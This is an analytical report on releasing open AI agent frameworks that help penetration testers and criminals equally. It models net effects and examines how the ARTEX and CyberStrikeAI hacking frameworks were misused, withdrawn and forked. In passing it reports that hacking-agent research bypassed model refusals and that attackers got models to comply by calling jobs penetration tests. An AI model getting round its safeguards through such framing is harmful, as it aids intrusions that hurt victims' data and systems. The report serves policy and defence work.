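# Whether to release open AI agent frameworks that help legitimate and malicious users equally

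## What an agent framework is and why equal uplift makes release hard to judge

An agent framework is software that turns a large language model into an agent, which can plan a task, use tools, look at the results and keep going until it reaches its goal. Programmers use agent frameworks to write and repair code. Security specialists use them for penetration testing, which is attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Criminals can use the same software to attack systems without permission. Developers of a framework therefore have to decide whether to publish it, hold it back or do something in between, and the decision is hardest when the framework helps security specialists and criminals equally.

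### What a framework adds to a language model

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. It can write good instructions for scanning a network, but it cannot run the scan, read the output, or remember the results an hour later. The framework supplies those abilities. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) expresses this as "Agent = Model + Harness", where "harness" is another word for the framework. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), an explainer on the hacking framework ARTEX, Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compared an agent to a car, with the model as the engine and the harness as the body, frame and wheels.

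Writers use "harness", "scaffold" and "framework" for much the same thing, though Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, reserves "framework" for a related idea. Macedo's definition of a harness is useful whatever the label, and sets four conditions, each justified by what goes wrong without it. The system must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, or it will answer once and stop. It must give the model tools, without which the model cannot perceive or change anything outside itself. It must manage the context, meaning the text the model can take into account at one time, or old output will accumulate and obscure the useful part. And it must have at least one control, such as a limit or an automatic check, that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. Without controls, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reported.

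*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop into eight stages. In a penetration test, they would run roughly as follows. The user names a target, and the framework turns the request into a working description of the task (perception). It looks up relevant material, such as notes on known flaws, in a knowledge store (retrieval). The model draws conclusions from that material (reasoning) and splits the goal into ordered steps: find the machines, list the programs running on them, look for a flaw, and try to exploit it (planning). The model picks a tool for the first step (action selection), the framework runs the tool (execution) and returns the result (observation), and the model checks its work before the next round (reflection). Simple agents skip some of these stages. Memory sits outside the loop and carries information between steps or sessions.

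Some frameworks split the work among several agents. A planner breaks up the task, one or more executors carry out the steps, and a critic checks the results. Macedo treats this as a design choice, since one model in a loop with tools and controls is already an agent, but it can greatly affect performance. Shahriar and colleagues cite HPTSA, a research system in which a planner sends specialist agents after different classes of website flaw. Without that coordination, its success rate on the first attempt falls by a factor of 13.

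A good deal of an agent's ability comes from its framework, or harness, judging by cases where researchers kept the model and changed what surrounded it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) collects several. On a set of 50 mobile-software tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The two setups were not held to the same amount of computing, so some of the gap may reflect that rather than design. In a tighter comparison, with the model and tasks fixed, changing the harness raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. These are programming tests, and the size of the effect in hacking may differ. Still, a developer who publishes a framework is giving users a real increase in capability, even though someone else built the model.

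### Why one can be open while the other is closed

A model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, and Gertler and colleagues place the weights outside the harness. This separation matters for release because different people usually control the weights and the framework. A student can publish a framework on a code-sharing site while the model behind it stays on the servers of a company that charges for each use, keeps logs and can close accounts. A company can also publish a model's weights and keep its best framework private.

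When a framework depends on a hosted model, the model's provider can also screen requests and turn away attackers, but this screening is unreliable. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited 54 papers that present autonomous hacking agents and found that 17% bypassed a model's refusals, while another 6% chose a model because its refusals were weaker. Shahriar and colleagues found that some models that refuse a hacking task when asked directly will complete it inside a framework. If the framework also runs on downloadable weights, attackers can avoid the provider's screening entirely.

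Model providers' safeguards can also block legitimate users. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried in July 2026 to analyse an intrusion into its own systems. Commercial models refused the material because it contained real attack commands, so the response team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. A developer therefore cannot assume that the model provider will separate legitimate users from malicious ones after the framework is released.

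### The range of release options

Release is usually a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges AI systems along six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Frameworks can be arranged in a similar way, though the levels differ.

| Option | What outsiders receive | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | Nothing, or the bare news that the framework exists | Anything, including a later release |
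| Paper only | A description of the design and the results | Keep the code back, until a skilled reader rebuilds it |
| Code with parts withheld | A partial framework, for instance one without its attack instructions | Keep the missing parts back, until someone replaces them |
| Vetted users | The whole framework, for people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | Refuse applicants; cut off users if the software runs on the developer's servers |
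| Restrictive licence | The whole code, under terms that forbid misuse | Take legal action against violators it can find |
| Fully open | The whole code, with permission to copy, change and share it | Publish updates |

The order of the middle options is debatable. Vetting gives everything to a few people, while partial code gives something to everyone, so it isn't obvious which is more open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) makes the related point that the benefits and risks of releasing a model depend on which components are released together. A restrictive licence is also weaker than its place in the order suggests, because it binds companies with lawyers but does not deter criminals who are already willing to break into a hospital.

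Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that an original insight matters most to highly capable readers, who can build the rest themselves, and that code matters most to readers who can't. Publishing a paper without code therefore stops novices from using the work but does little to stop experts.

A developer can also release a framework in stages, each more open than the last. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed this for AI systems, with papers and architecture released first, then hosted access, and the weights last. Returning to a less open stage is harder, because published code can remain available in forks, which are independent copies, even after the original is deleted.

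The usual rule in computer security for when to publish an exploit is little help in deciding when to release an agent framework. Someone who writes a program to exploit a particular flaw can warn the maker of the flawed product and publish after the repair. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out that a general hacking agent does not target a particular flaw. Its developers therefore have no single maker to warn or repair to wait for.

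Researchers choose full release or restriction more often than something in between, and they often do not say what they chose. In the audit by Happe and Cito, 39% of the papers released their code, 11% published the attack prompts without the full code, and 7% withheld the software or restricted access for security reasons. The other 43% did not mention availability.

### Equal uplift

Uplift is how much better, faster or cheaper someone can do a task with a tool than without it. Uplift is equal when the tool helps legitimate and malicious users by the same amount. Shahriar and colleagues report one measurement of uplift, in which an agent exploited 87% of a set of recently published software flaws at about $8.80 per exploit. The estimated cost of using a human expert was roughly 2.8 times as high.

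An offensive framework, one built to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, should help legitimate and malicious users about equally. A hired tester and an intruder do nearly the same work until they get in. They scan the same machines, try the same flaws and need the same password. Of the 113 security applications that Shahriar and colleagues reviewed, 60 had capabilities that were directly offensive or broadly usable for both attack and defense. A defensive label does not rule out offensive use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, notes that tools for detecting software flaws may also help attackers find a way in.

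After the break-in, the tester writes a report, and the system's owner still has to read it, find the money for a repair and make it, while the intruder already has what they broke in for. Helping both equally with the break-in can therefore have quite unequal effects. In an extreme example from Shevlane and Dafoe, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge would give two hostile countries the same information, but it would help neither of them build a better bunker.

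Direct tests of equal uplift are rare. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked and defended live systems under shared rules. When a defence counted only if the defender's services stayed up, there was no statistically significant difference between attack and defence success. This is some evidence against an automatic advantage for attackers, but it doesn't prove equality. The contests also gave every defender an agent and a reason to use it immediately, which real organisations often lack. Happe and colleagues judge that hacking agents favour attackers in the short term, and say that a tool-maker should withhold a tool that lowers the barrier to misuse significantly more than it aids defence. If a tool helps both sides equally, applying that rule requires an estimate of how many people would use it for each purpose and what the consequences would be.

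### A simple model of the net effect

The following model is this report's own. It is meant to expose the logic of the problem, and its inputs are invented:

net effect = u[(1 − a)Nv − (1 − b)Mh]

Here u is the uplift, which is the same for everyone. N is the number of legitimate users, and v is the value each produces per unit of uplift. M is the number of malicious users, and h is the harm each does per unit of uplift. Prior availability, a for legitimate users and b for malicious users, is the share of the uplift they could already get elsewhere, such as from an older framework or a commercial product. If a is 0.9, the new release gives legitimate users only the remaining tenth.

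Suppose u = 1, 10,000 legitimate users gain $2,000 each, and 100 malicious users each cause $150,000 of harm. If nobody could get the uplift elsewhere (a = b = 0), the benefit is $20 million, the harm is $15 million and the net effect is +$5 million. If both groups could already get 90% of the uplift elsewhere (a = b = 0.9), the benefit falls to $2 million, the harm to $1.5 million and the net effect to +$0.5 million.

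The sign stays the same because, when a and b are equal, the factor (1 − a) comes outside the bracket, and the sign depends only on whether the total benefit, Nv, is larger than the total harm, Mh. If the harm per malicious user rises to $250,000, the two results become −$5 million and −$0.5 million. Defending a release on the grounds that criminals can get the same thing elsewhere is therefore incomplete, because if testers can get it elsewhere too, the release adds little for them as well. Prior availability shrinks the benefit and the harm together, so it lowers the stakes of the decision but cannot by itself justify release.

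Low stakes can even be a reason not to publish. A release may also carry a cost that stays the same however low the stakes are, such as a $1 million allowance for irreversible consequences. If lower stakes reduce the net gain from $5 million to $0.5 million, the gain no longer covers that cost.

The idea behind a and b comes from Shevlane and Dafoe, who call it counterfactual possession and apply it to both attackers and defenders. People debating open model weights use a one-sided version called marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. The published model closest to the formula is Commey's model of open-weight releases. In it, a release that is useful to degree q adds q × (1 − p) to a group's expected capability, where p is the chance that the group would have found an adequate substitute by then anyway.

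Nobody has good values for the quantities needed to judge a release. Commey lists six that remain unmeasured, including the time that sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each need to find a substitute, and the harm done by attackers who could not act without an easy public release. Commey compared four release policies across thousands of invented combinations of inputs. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of cases when the inputs varied within narrow bounds and in 32.3% when they varied within wide ones, so the answer depends in good part on which bounds the analyst picks.

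### What can break the tie

Before the release, one group may already have more of its uplift than the other. With the original numbers, if legitimate users already have 90% of theirs and malicious users have 50%, the release adds $2 million of benefit and $7.5 million of harm, for a net harm of $5.5 million. If legitimate users instead have 50% and malicious users have 90%, the release has a net benefit of $8.5 million.

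Whether release helps defenders more than attackers depends on the attacker. A state agency or a rich criminal group can steal a tool, buy access through an intermediary or build its own, while a small company's security team often cannot. If these were the only two groups, publishing would mostly help the defenders. But Commey also identifies opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a tool and so gain nearly the whole uplift. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point with their "Goldilocks zone", the people who gain most from publication because they can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. Easy-to-use software extends this zone to people with very little skill. Meyers told ABC News that with agentic harnesses "you only need the intent to be successful". What the best hackers already have therefore does not show how much a framework would help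 people who lack such tools, and b has to cover both groups.

Developers sometimes defend a release by arguing that another group will soon make the same thing available. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard this argument and ask instead what policy one would want the whole field to follow. That seems right because it avoids circular reasoning. If ten developers each release because they expect the other nine to, together they create the availability that each uses as a justification. Their approach is less helpful to a developer who knows that nine equivalents are already online.

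Speed of use matters because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. According to FBI figures reported by ABC News, some attackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in less than three hours. The design of the agents widens this gap. Among the systems that Shahriar and colleagues classified, 39 of 47 offensive ones ran from start to finish with little or no human approval, compared with 5 of 35 defensive ones. Requiring approval for defensive agents is sensible, because an agent that wrongly disconnects a server can do serious damage, but it takes time. In the net-effect model, delay lowers v. If slow repairs halve v to $1,000 in the first example, the result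 drops from +$5 million to −$5 million, even though uplift is still equal.

A head start helps defenders only if they use it to deploy protection. In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average to do so, and attackers need three months on average to find a substitute. A year of exclusive access then gives defenders about an 11% chance of being ready before attackers, and no extension can raise that chance above one in nine (11.1%).

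An average does not capture the scale of harm well. The first example leaves a surplus of $5 million, which a single additional incident costing $6 million would turn into a net loss. Automation also changes the quantities in the formula. One attacker with a framework can work on many targets at once, which raises h, and a lower skill requirement brings in new attackers, which raises M. Legitimate users gain in both ways too, but the attackers' side may grow faster at first. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of skilled labour has limited the number of attacks, because there are more vulnerable companies than hackers to exploit them, so cheaper labour turns fairly directly into more attacks. The longer run may be better for defenders. Murphy and Stone discuss a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, which holds that heavy investment eventually favours the defender because a fixed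 system contains a finite number of flaws and a determined owner can find them. However, Murphy and Stone doubt that most companies will invest that heavily before an attack has hurt them.

The remaining tie-breaker is irreversibility, which favors withholding. A developer who withholds a framework can still publish it the next day, but one who publishes it can delete only the original, not the copies others have made. Frameworks have an additional problem, because users can plug in a better model later and the developer cannot prevent this. Happe and colleagues report that the success rate of cochise, an experimental hacking framework, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that appeared around November 2025. If u grows twentyfold in the first example, a net gain of $5 million becomes one of $100 million, and a net loss of $5 million becomes one of $100 million. The developer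 therefore has to judge on the day of release whether the net effect will be positive or negative with models that do not yet exist. Few researchers seem to try. In the audit by Happe and Cito, nine of the 54 papers discussed how future models would affect their agents' performance, and two of those nine acknowledged that the potential for abuse would also grow.

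## The release and withdrawal of ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI

ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI are open-source offensive security frameworks. Their owners withdrew them seven weeks apart in the autumn of 2026, after attackers had used them. Both owners describe their software as a tool for authorised penetration testing, and both had published all of its code. The withdrawals give some evidence of how much of a release a developer can undo, and of how much difference the releases had made.

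### ARTEX from publication to withdrawal

A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July 2026. *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (YAC News, 2026) gives the fullest chronology and adds that the Wall Street Journal has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese engineer. Autumn-27 already had a following from publishing ScopeSentry, a popular program for mapping an organisation's machines on the internet. ARTEX added a team of AI agents to that kind of scanning. Within ten weeks it had between 1,500 and 2,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark.

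Autumn-27 released ARTEX under the AGPL-3.0 licence, which lets anyone use, copy and change a program for any purpose, provided that they share the source code of their own versions on the same terms. A copyright holder cannot revoke the licence for people who follow its conditions, so Autumn-27 could stop publishing ARTEX at any time but could not use copyright to stop those people from publishing it.

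ARTEX has an ordinary multi-agent design. The user types a goal in everyday language, and specialised agents turn it into commands and run them with little further help. It has no model of its own, so the user connects one from a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers mostly chose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which had no visible safeguards when the user presented the job as a penetration test. Screening by model providers evidently did little to hinder these attackers.

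Attackers were using ARTEX within about three weeks. By mid-August, one group had exposed its prompts, session histories and ARTEX settings by leaving folders open to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. The security company CrowdStrike published its findings on the group on 7 October.

Autumn-27 responded the next day in a statement on GitHub, denying any part in the attacks. The developer said that ARTEX was for learning, research and authorised testing, and called the misuse "entirely counter to my original intent" (translation quoted in Cox, 2026, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*). Autumn-27 also said that ARTEX would get no more updates and would become closed source. The public repository disappeared at about the same time. GitHub shows the same error page for deleted and private projects, so outsiders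 cannot tell whether Autumn-27 erased the code or kept it.

The FBI issued its alert, FLASH-20261113-001, on 13 November. By then ARTEX had been publicly available for 74 days and then officially unavailable for 36. The FBI warned that it was still spreading through forks, archived copies, translations and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. Neither the FBI nor Google, which has also mentioned ARTEX PRO, has named the seller, so it is unclear whether Autumn-27 is involved.

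### What attackers did with ARTEX

The group that CrowdStrike described had attacked banks in South Korea. CrowdStrike believes the group was Chinese, wanted money and was not working for a state. It broke into a loan-enquiry service for brokers at one bank and a mobile system for employees at another, and took sensitive data from both. The FBI estimates that thieves took personal information on about 67,000 people across all the ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions. Besides ARTEX, the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and xAI's Grok, so some of those people might have had their data stolen even if Autumn-27 had published nothing.

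On 21 October, Microsoft disclosed a larger campaign in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). It blamed Storm-0940, its name for a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group had taken control of the cloud identity of a backup application made by ConnectWise, whose software IT contractors use to manage their customers' systems. Because the application connects to many customers' Microsoft 365 accounts, its identity gave the group a way to approach all of them. The group then used ARTEX to automate much of the repetitive work. Microsoft, quoted in Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026), said the group used it to "reach more than 2,250 tenants" (individual organisations' separate areas within Microsoft's cloud), trying to sign in up to 2,900 times a minute.

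The figure of 2,250 tenants reached through the ConnectWise compromise is best read as a count of targets, and the number of victims must be lower. In one version of the FBI's alert, the compromise "enabled access" to the tenants, but the text reprinted six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) has "attempted sign-ins" instead. The reprinted wording fits better with Microsoft's own account, quoted in Greig's *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (2026). Microsoft said that most of the group's targeting failed, although the group gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations".

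The FBI's widely repeated figure of under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access also comes from Microsoft's investigation of Storm-0940. It reflects what a practised group can do with ARTEX when an attack goes well, which may be very different from what a typical user achieves. People were also still directing the work. The security company Huntress concluded in *AI, Scripts, Operator* that its own records of the ConnectWise attack were consistent with scripted tools controlled by a human operator.

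The attacks continued after the withdrawal. On 5 November Microsoft reported that hackers were using ARTEX and similar frameworks to search public GitHub projects for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in their code. According to *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026), Microsoft's researchers saw sign-ins to organisations' accounts with stolen credentials from 28 October, 20 days after Autumn-27's statement.

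### Counting the copies

Several groups have tried to measure how far ARTEX spread, but they counted different things. Most looked for its console, the web page from which a user controls the agents. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) gives a count by Censys, an internet-scanning company. *FBI* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) repeats a later and much larger count reported by The Hacker News, a security news site.

| What was counted | Result | What the number leaves uncertain |
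|---|---|---|
| Consoles visible to Censys, early November | 1,465 host machines | About 650 belonged to two groups of identically configured machines, which leaves roughly 815 distinct installations |
| Visible consoles in the FBI's alert, early November | Over 1,600 | Installations behind firewalls or on private networks are missing |
| Consoles in web-crawl data, 1 June to 24 November | 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal | The total is cumulative and includes researchers and authorised testers |
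| Compiled copies examined by the security company ReversingLabs | 184 samples in 11 fork families | Variants of the software say little about the number of users |
| A tampered copy on Docker Hub, a registry of ready-to-run software | About 9,000 downloads, and 62 installations online between 2 and 4 November | One user can download a package many times |

None of these figures measures how many users were criminals. TechRadar's article opens by describing as malicious the installations that Censys found, but Censys stressed that not all of them were. On 155 machines, about a tenth of the total, it also found at least one tool common in attacks, such as Cobalt Strike. Authorised testers use Cobalt Strike too, so some of the 155 may have belonged to legitimate users, and the count would miss an attacker who kept other tools on a separate machine. The console does not need to be on the public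 internet, so the scans found people who had set it up carelessly or did not mind being seen, and a capable state group is less likely to be among them.

ReversingLabs's work suggests another reason for undercounting. Some of the forks had new names, such as AntiFox and ScopeWeaver, and some were disguised with innocuous page titles. The signs of an ARTEX attack that the FBI published in December included the word "artex" in file names and in the labels that software sends with its web requests, but a renamed copy may not contain that word.

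The tampered Docker copy put its own users at risk. According to a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, described by YAC News, the package contained a hidden backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. The Alliance found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor, but a legitimate tester who installed this version might have exposed a client's secrets.

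### Why people kept distributing it

Cox interviewed several people who were still offering ARTEX on GitHub in late November. Judging by the headline quotation, they argued that "the code is already copied everywhere". A second headline, from Cox's newsletter, is a refusal: *I'm not going to remove the repository* (2026).

The argument is somewhat convincing for someone who only keeps an old copy online, because by November deleting one more copy would have made little difference to anyone looking for ARTEX. But it is also circular, and Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard it.

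The "already everywhere" argument is much weaker for people who improve the software. One fork is presented as a continuously maintained version of Autumn-27's code, and another is an English translation. ABC News reported that the original had a Chinese-language interface, and Meyers joked that a colleague's grandmother could use ARTEX as long as she spoke Mandarin. A translation removes the language barrier, and a maintainer repairs faults that would otherwise have accumulated, so both give users help that was not already available.

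### CyberStrikeAI and the move to a closed edition

CyberStrikeAI had a larger public following than ARTEX. Before its removal, the project had more than 7,400 stars and 1,300 forks on GitHub, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Its makers advertised it as a single program that combined planning, execution, human oversight and a replayable record of the agents' work. They also told users to run it only on systems they owned or had explicit permission to test, but the software did not enforce this.

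ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and left the free version online. In November, researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky described attacks on educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. After breaking in, the attackers used CyberStrikeAI to get from exploring the network to controlling all of it. Censys meanwhile found at least 70 machines that ran both ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, so some users evidently used the two together.

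On 26 November ThreatBook announced that it had permanently removed CyberStrikeAI and related projects from GitHub and similar sites. It said it did so because attackers were increasingly using AI testing tools, including its own. ThreatBook replaced the free edition with a closed one that has more advanced features and is offered only to verified enterprises, as part of a commercial product called RedAgents. It also warned users to question the safety of any forks found elsewhere. Four days later, The Hacker News found that independent forks were still accessible.

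ThreatBook also had a commercial reason to close the free version, which competed with its paid product, and a warning about unsafe forks is good advertising for the official edition. The stated reason may still be true, and the backdoored copy of ARTEX shows that the warning was fair. But ThreatBook had less to lose than a developer with nothing to sell, so its decision is weak evidence that vetted access will appeal to developers in general.

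The new arrangement lets ThreatBook refuse customers and keep future features from people it has not checked. It has no such control over the copies people had already made, which will probably remain useful for some time because users can connect them to newer models.

### What governments found

The first public warning about this kind of framework came in September 2025, when the security company Check Point reported that criminals on underground forums were discussing the newly published HexStrike AI. The framework connects language models to a large collection of existing security tools, and the criminals hoped to use it against recently disclosed flaws in Citrix networking products. This was evidence of interest, not of successful attacks, but anyone who published a similar framework in July 2026 had ten months' notice that criminals would want it.

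By late November 2026, the Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies were describing actual intrusions. Within days of each other, they warned of automated attacks using ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and other frameworks, including the general-purpose DeepSeek Harness. The Swiss agency added that the number of AI agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October. That figure covers AI agents in general, so it does not show that attacks doubled.

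The most useful finding for the release question comes from *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert dated 30 November 2026 from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The alert names ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. CISA concluded that such frameworks let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, so that more organisations come under attack and each faces a greater variety of attempts. It also concluded that the frameworks do not change attackers' techniques or the flaws they exploit.

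Italy's agency put more weight on what the agents could do. It had seen them combine minor flaws into a serious attack, and write malicious code during an intrusion to get past a computer's defences. It also judged that attackers with little organisation could now achieve results that used to require skilled people. The two accounts are compatible. Combining small flaws is an old technique that takes patience and experience, and software that does it automatically can let amateurs use it too. Meyers, of CrowdStrike, shares CISA's view of the methods. He told ABC News that "there's nothing new under the sun here" and that defenders know how to respond.

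The FBI's case details partly support this. Ordinary protective software on the victim's computers blocked ARTEX's attempts to reach the central servers that manage user accounts. The observed behaviour also included an inventory of the Windows machines without CrowdStrike's protection. ARTEX generates a lot of conspicuous traffic, which should set off alarms, but the FBI warned that an attack may finish before anyone can organise a response. Familiar defences can work against these frameworks if they are already in place and act automatically.

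CISA's alert gives much less information about the amount of harm. The agency said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving offensive frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies attackers had breached. ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026) notes that the alert, which CISA wrote with Canada's Cyber Centre, contains no details of individual incidents. Several US departments, including Defense, Treasury and Justice, had reported breaches in the preceding weeks, but the timing alone does not connect the breaches with ARTEX or any other framework.

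The same caution applies to the failures that disrupted Microsoft services, banks and air travel in the US in mid-November. They attracted speculation because they began in the week of the FBI's alert. Newsweek reported on 17 November that no evidence linked them to ARTEX, and officials later attributed most of them to technical faults.

The FBI widened its warning on 5 December in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). (A Trump administration order requires US agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence".) The FBI presented ARTEX as one example of a general shift towards automated attacks, and said that campaigns since at least October had hit sectors including government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI did not identify the agencies or the attackers,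 and announced no arrests. It is thus well established that offensive frameworks were involved in breaches of US government systems, but the public does not know how many breaches there were or what part ARTEX played.

### Did withdrawing ARTEX achieve anything?

The argument that the withdrawal achieved nothing rests mainly on the crawl data. Of the 8,427 consoles, 831 appeared before the withdrawal and 7,596 after it. If the first 831 all appeared during the 74 days when ARTEX was officially available, the average was about 11 new consoles a day. In the 47 days from the withdrawal to 24 November, the average was about 162 a day, more than 14 times as high.

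That is strong evidence that the withdrawal did not stop people from getting ARTEX, but poor evidence about whether it slowed them down, because CrowdStrike had published its report only one day before the withdrawal. News of a powerful free hacking tool would have attracted criminals, researchers and curious programmers whatever Autumn-27 did next. Without the withdrawal, the rate might have been 162 a day, or 300. Some of the apparent growth may also not be real, since an installation that moves to a new internet address can be counted twice, and people who scan for ARTEX get better at recognising it.

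A fairer test would compare ARTEX with a similar framework that received as much publicity but stayed on GitHub. Another would follow the forks to see whether they fell behind without the original developer. Nobody seems to have published either kind of study. ThreatBook withdrew CyberStrikeAI only days before the latest warnings, too recently for anyone to have measured the effect.

The withdrawal probably ended Autumn-27's public improvements to the software, though other people took over some of that work. It probably also left newcomers without an official source, so they had to trust a stranger's copy. That may have put off some criminals, but it would also have put off careful testers, who have more reason to worry about where their software comes from.

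Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX after ten weeks, when attackers had been using it for at least seven, so the case is limited evidence about earlier withdrawals. A developer who withdrew a framework on its second day, with a dozen copies in circulation, might do better. However, the South Korean group had ARTEX about three weeks after publication, and a developer who waits for proof of misuse will nearly always act later than the first attackers. The evidence does not show that the withdrawal achieved nothing, but it plainly failed to recall the software, and developers should not count on withdrawal to do so when they decide to publish.

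### Would attackers have managed without it?

Storm-0940 best supports the view that the release made little difference. The group has been active since 2021, five years before ARTEX. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) describes its usual methods as trying common passwords on many accounts, exploiting programs exposed to the internet, and then adding its own credentials to applications that the victim already trusts. With ARTEX, it used much the same methods, but faster. Burke's *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (2026) quotes Microsoft describing attackers adding AI agents to "existing offensive security workflows".

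Attackers also had other frameworks. CISA lists four besides ARTEX, and ARTEX's documentation cites one of them, Cairn, as a design reference, so an important part of the idea was already public. Automated attacks were also happening without ARTEX. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a nearly autonomous attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026, before the first known misuse of ARTEX. In about four days, AI agents mapped 21 connected systems, took control of 85 accounts and stole more than 2,564 personnel records.

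This is good evidence that capable groups could break into organisations without ARTEX. But the claim that they "would have managed" leaves out how many organisations they would have broken into. In an invented example, a group that succeeds against 2% of its targets would have one victim a month if it attacked 50 organisations by hand, and 20 if a framework let it attack 1,000 with the same methods. In the net-effect model, a faster attacker has a higher h, the harm per malicious user, and CISA's finding that the techniques are old is no reason to lower it.

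The proper comparison, though, is with the next best framework, not with work by hand. If the group could have attacked 800 organisations with CyberStrikeAI, it would have had 16 victims instead of 20, and the release of ARTEX would account for the other four. If the alternative was nearly as good as ARTEX, the release accounts for almost none. No one has measured the difference. Storm-0940 and the South Korean group chose ARTEX when other frameworks were available, which suggests it had some advantage, but they may have chosen it just because it was free and had a Chinese interface.

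The rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute does not by itself show what the agents added, because ordinary scripts have long been able to try passwords at great speed. The short time from target to privileged access is better evidence because it includes the decisions between the steps. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, likewise reports that US agencies see an increase in speed and scale over traditional campaigns.

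The claim looks much weaker for unskilled attackers, at least in theory. The FBI said that ARTEX enables people with minimal expertise to run complex attacks on several targets at once, and Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian told ABC News that "even my grandmother can use it". These are informed judgements about the software, but neither of the two best-documented campaigns shows a novice at work. Storm-0940 is an experienced group, and the skill of the South Korean group is uncertain, though it left its own files open to the internet. If many novices are succeeding, they raise M, the number of malicious users, and a release would have caused that harm. The agencies have given no figures that would show whether this is happening.

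### The missing record of benefit

There is little evidence that ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI helped legitimate users. Thousands of people bookmarked the two projects, but criminals can bookmark projects too. The crawl data's compilers acknowledged that some of the exposed consoles belonged to researchers and authorised testers. ThreatBook evidently expects enterprises to pay for its closed edition, since companies rarely buy a project and develop a commercial version without expecting customers.

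All of this suggests that legitimate use exists, but doesn't show how much good it did. To judge that, one would want to know how many authorised tests used these frameworks, how many serious flaws they found that cheaper or older tools had missed, and how many of those flaws the owners repaired. It would also help to know how many small organisations could afford a test only because the software was free, since they lose most when a framework moves to a closed edition for verified enterprises.

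Part of the gap arises because harms are recorded more publicly than benefits. A theft of 67,000 people's data leads to investigations, and the FBI, CISA and half a dozen security companies have reason to publish what they find. A successful penetration test ends in a confidential report to one client, and an attack it prevents leaves no incident to investigate. The lack of published benefits is therefore not evidence that there were none. But Autumn-27 and ThreatBook had no public figures to weigh against the harm when they decided to withdraw the tools, and the people who still distribute copies have none to justify keeping them online.

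A framework's publisher could collect some of this evidence without exposing testing firms' clients. It could ask a few firms to report only totals, such as the number of flaws found and repaired, and compare them with results from the firms' usual tools. That would give a first estimate of two values in the net-effect model: v, the value per legitimate user, and a, the prior availability of similar tools to those users. Both are still guesses for ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI.

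## General-purpose frameworks used in attacks: Hermes Agent, DeepSeek Harness and Claude Code

ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI are tools for breaking into computer systems, so withdrawing them mainly affected people who wanted to do that, with or without permission. Attackers have also used frameworks made for ordinary work such as programming and research. Attackers need the same features as other users: running commands, fetching files from the internet and keeping track of a long task. Developers can't remove these features and still have an agent, so general-purpose frameworks are the hardest to release without helping attackers as much as legitimate users.

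### What one hacker did with Hermes Agent

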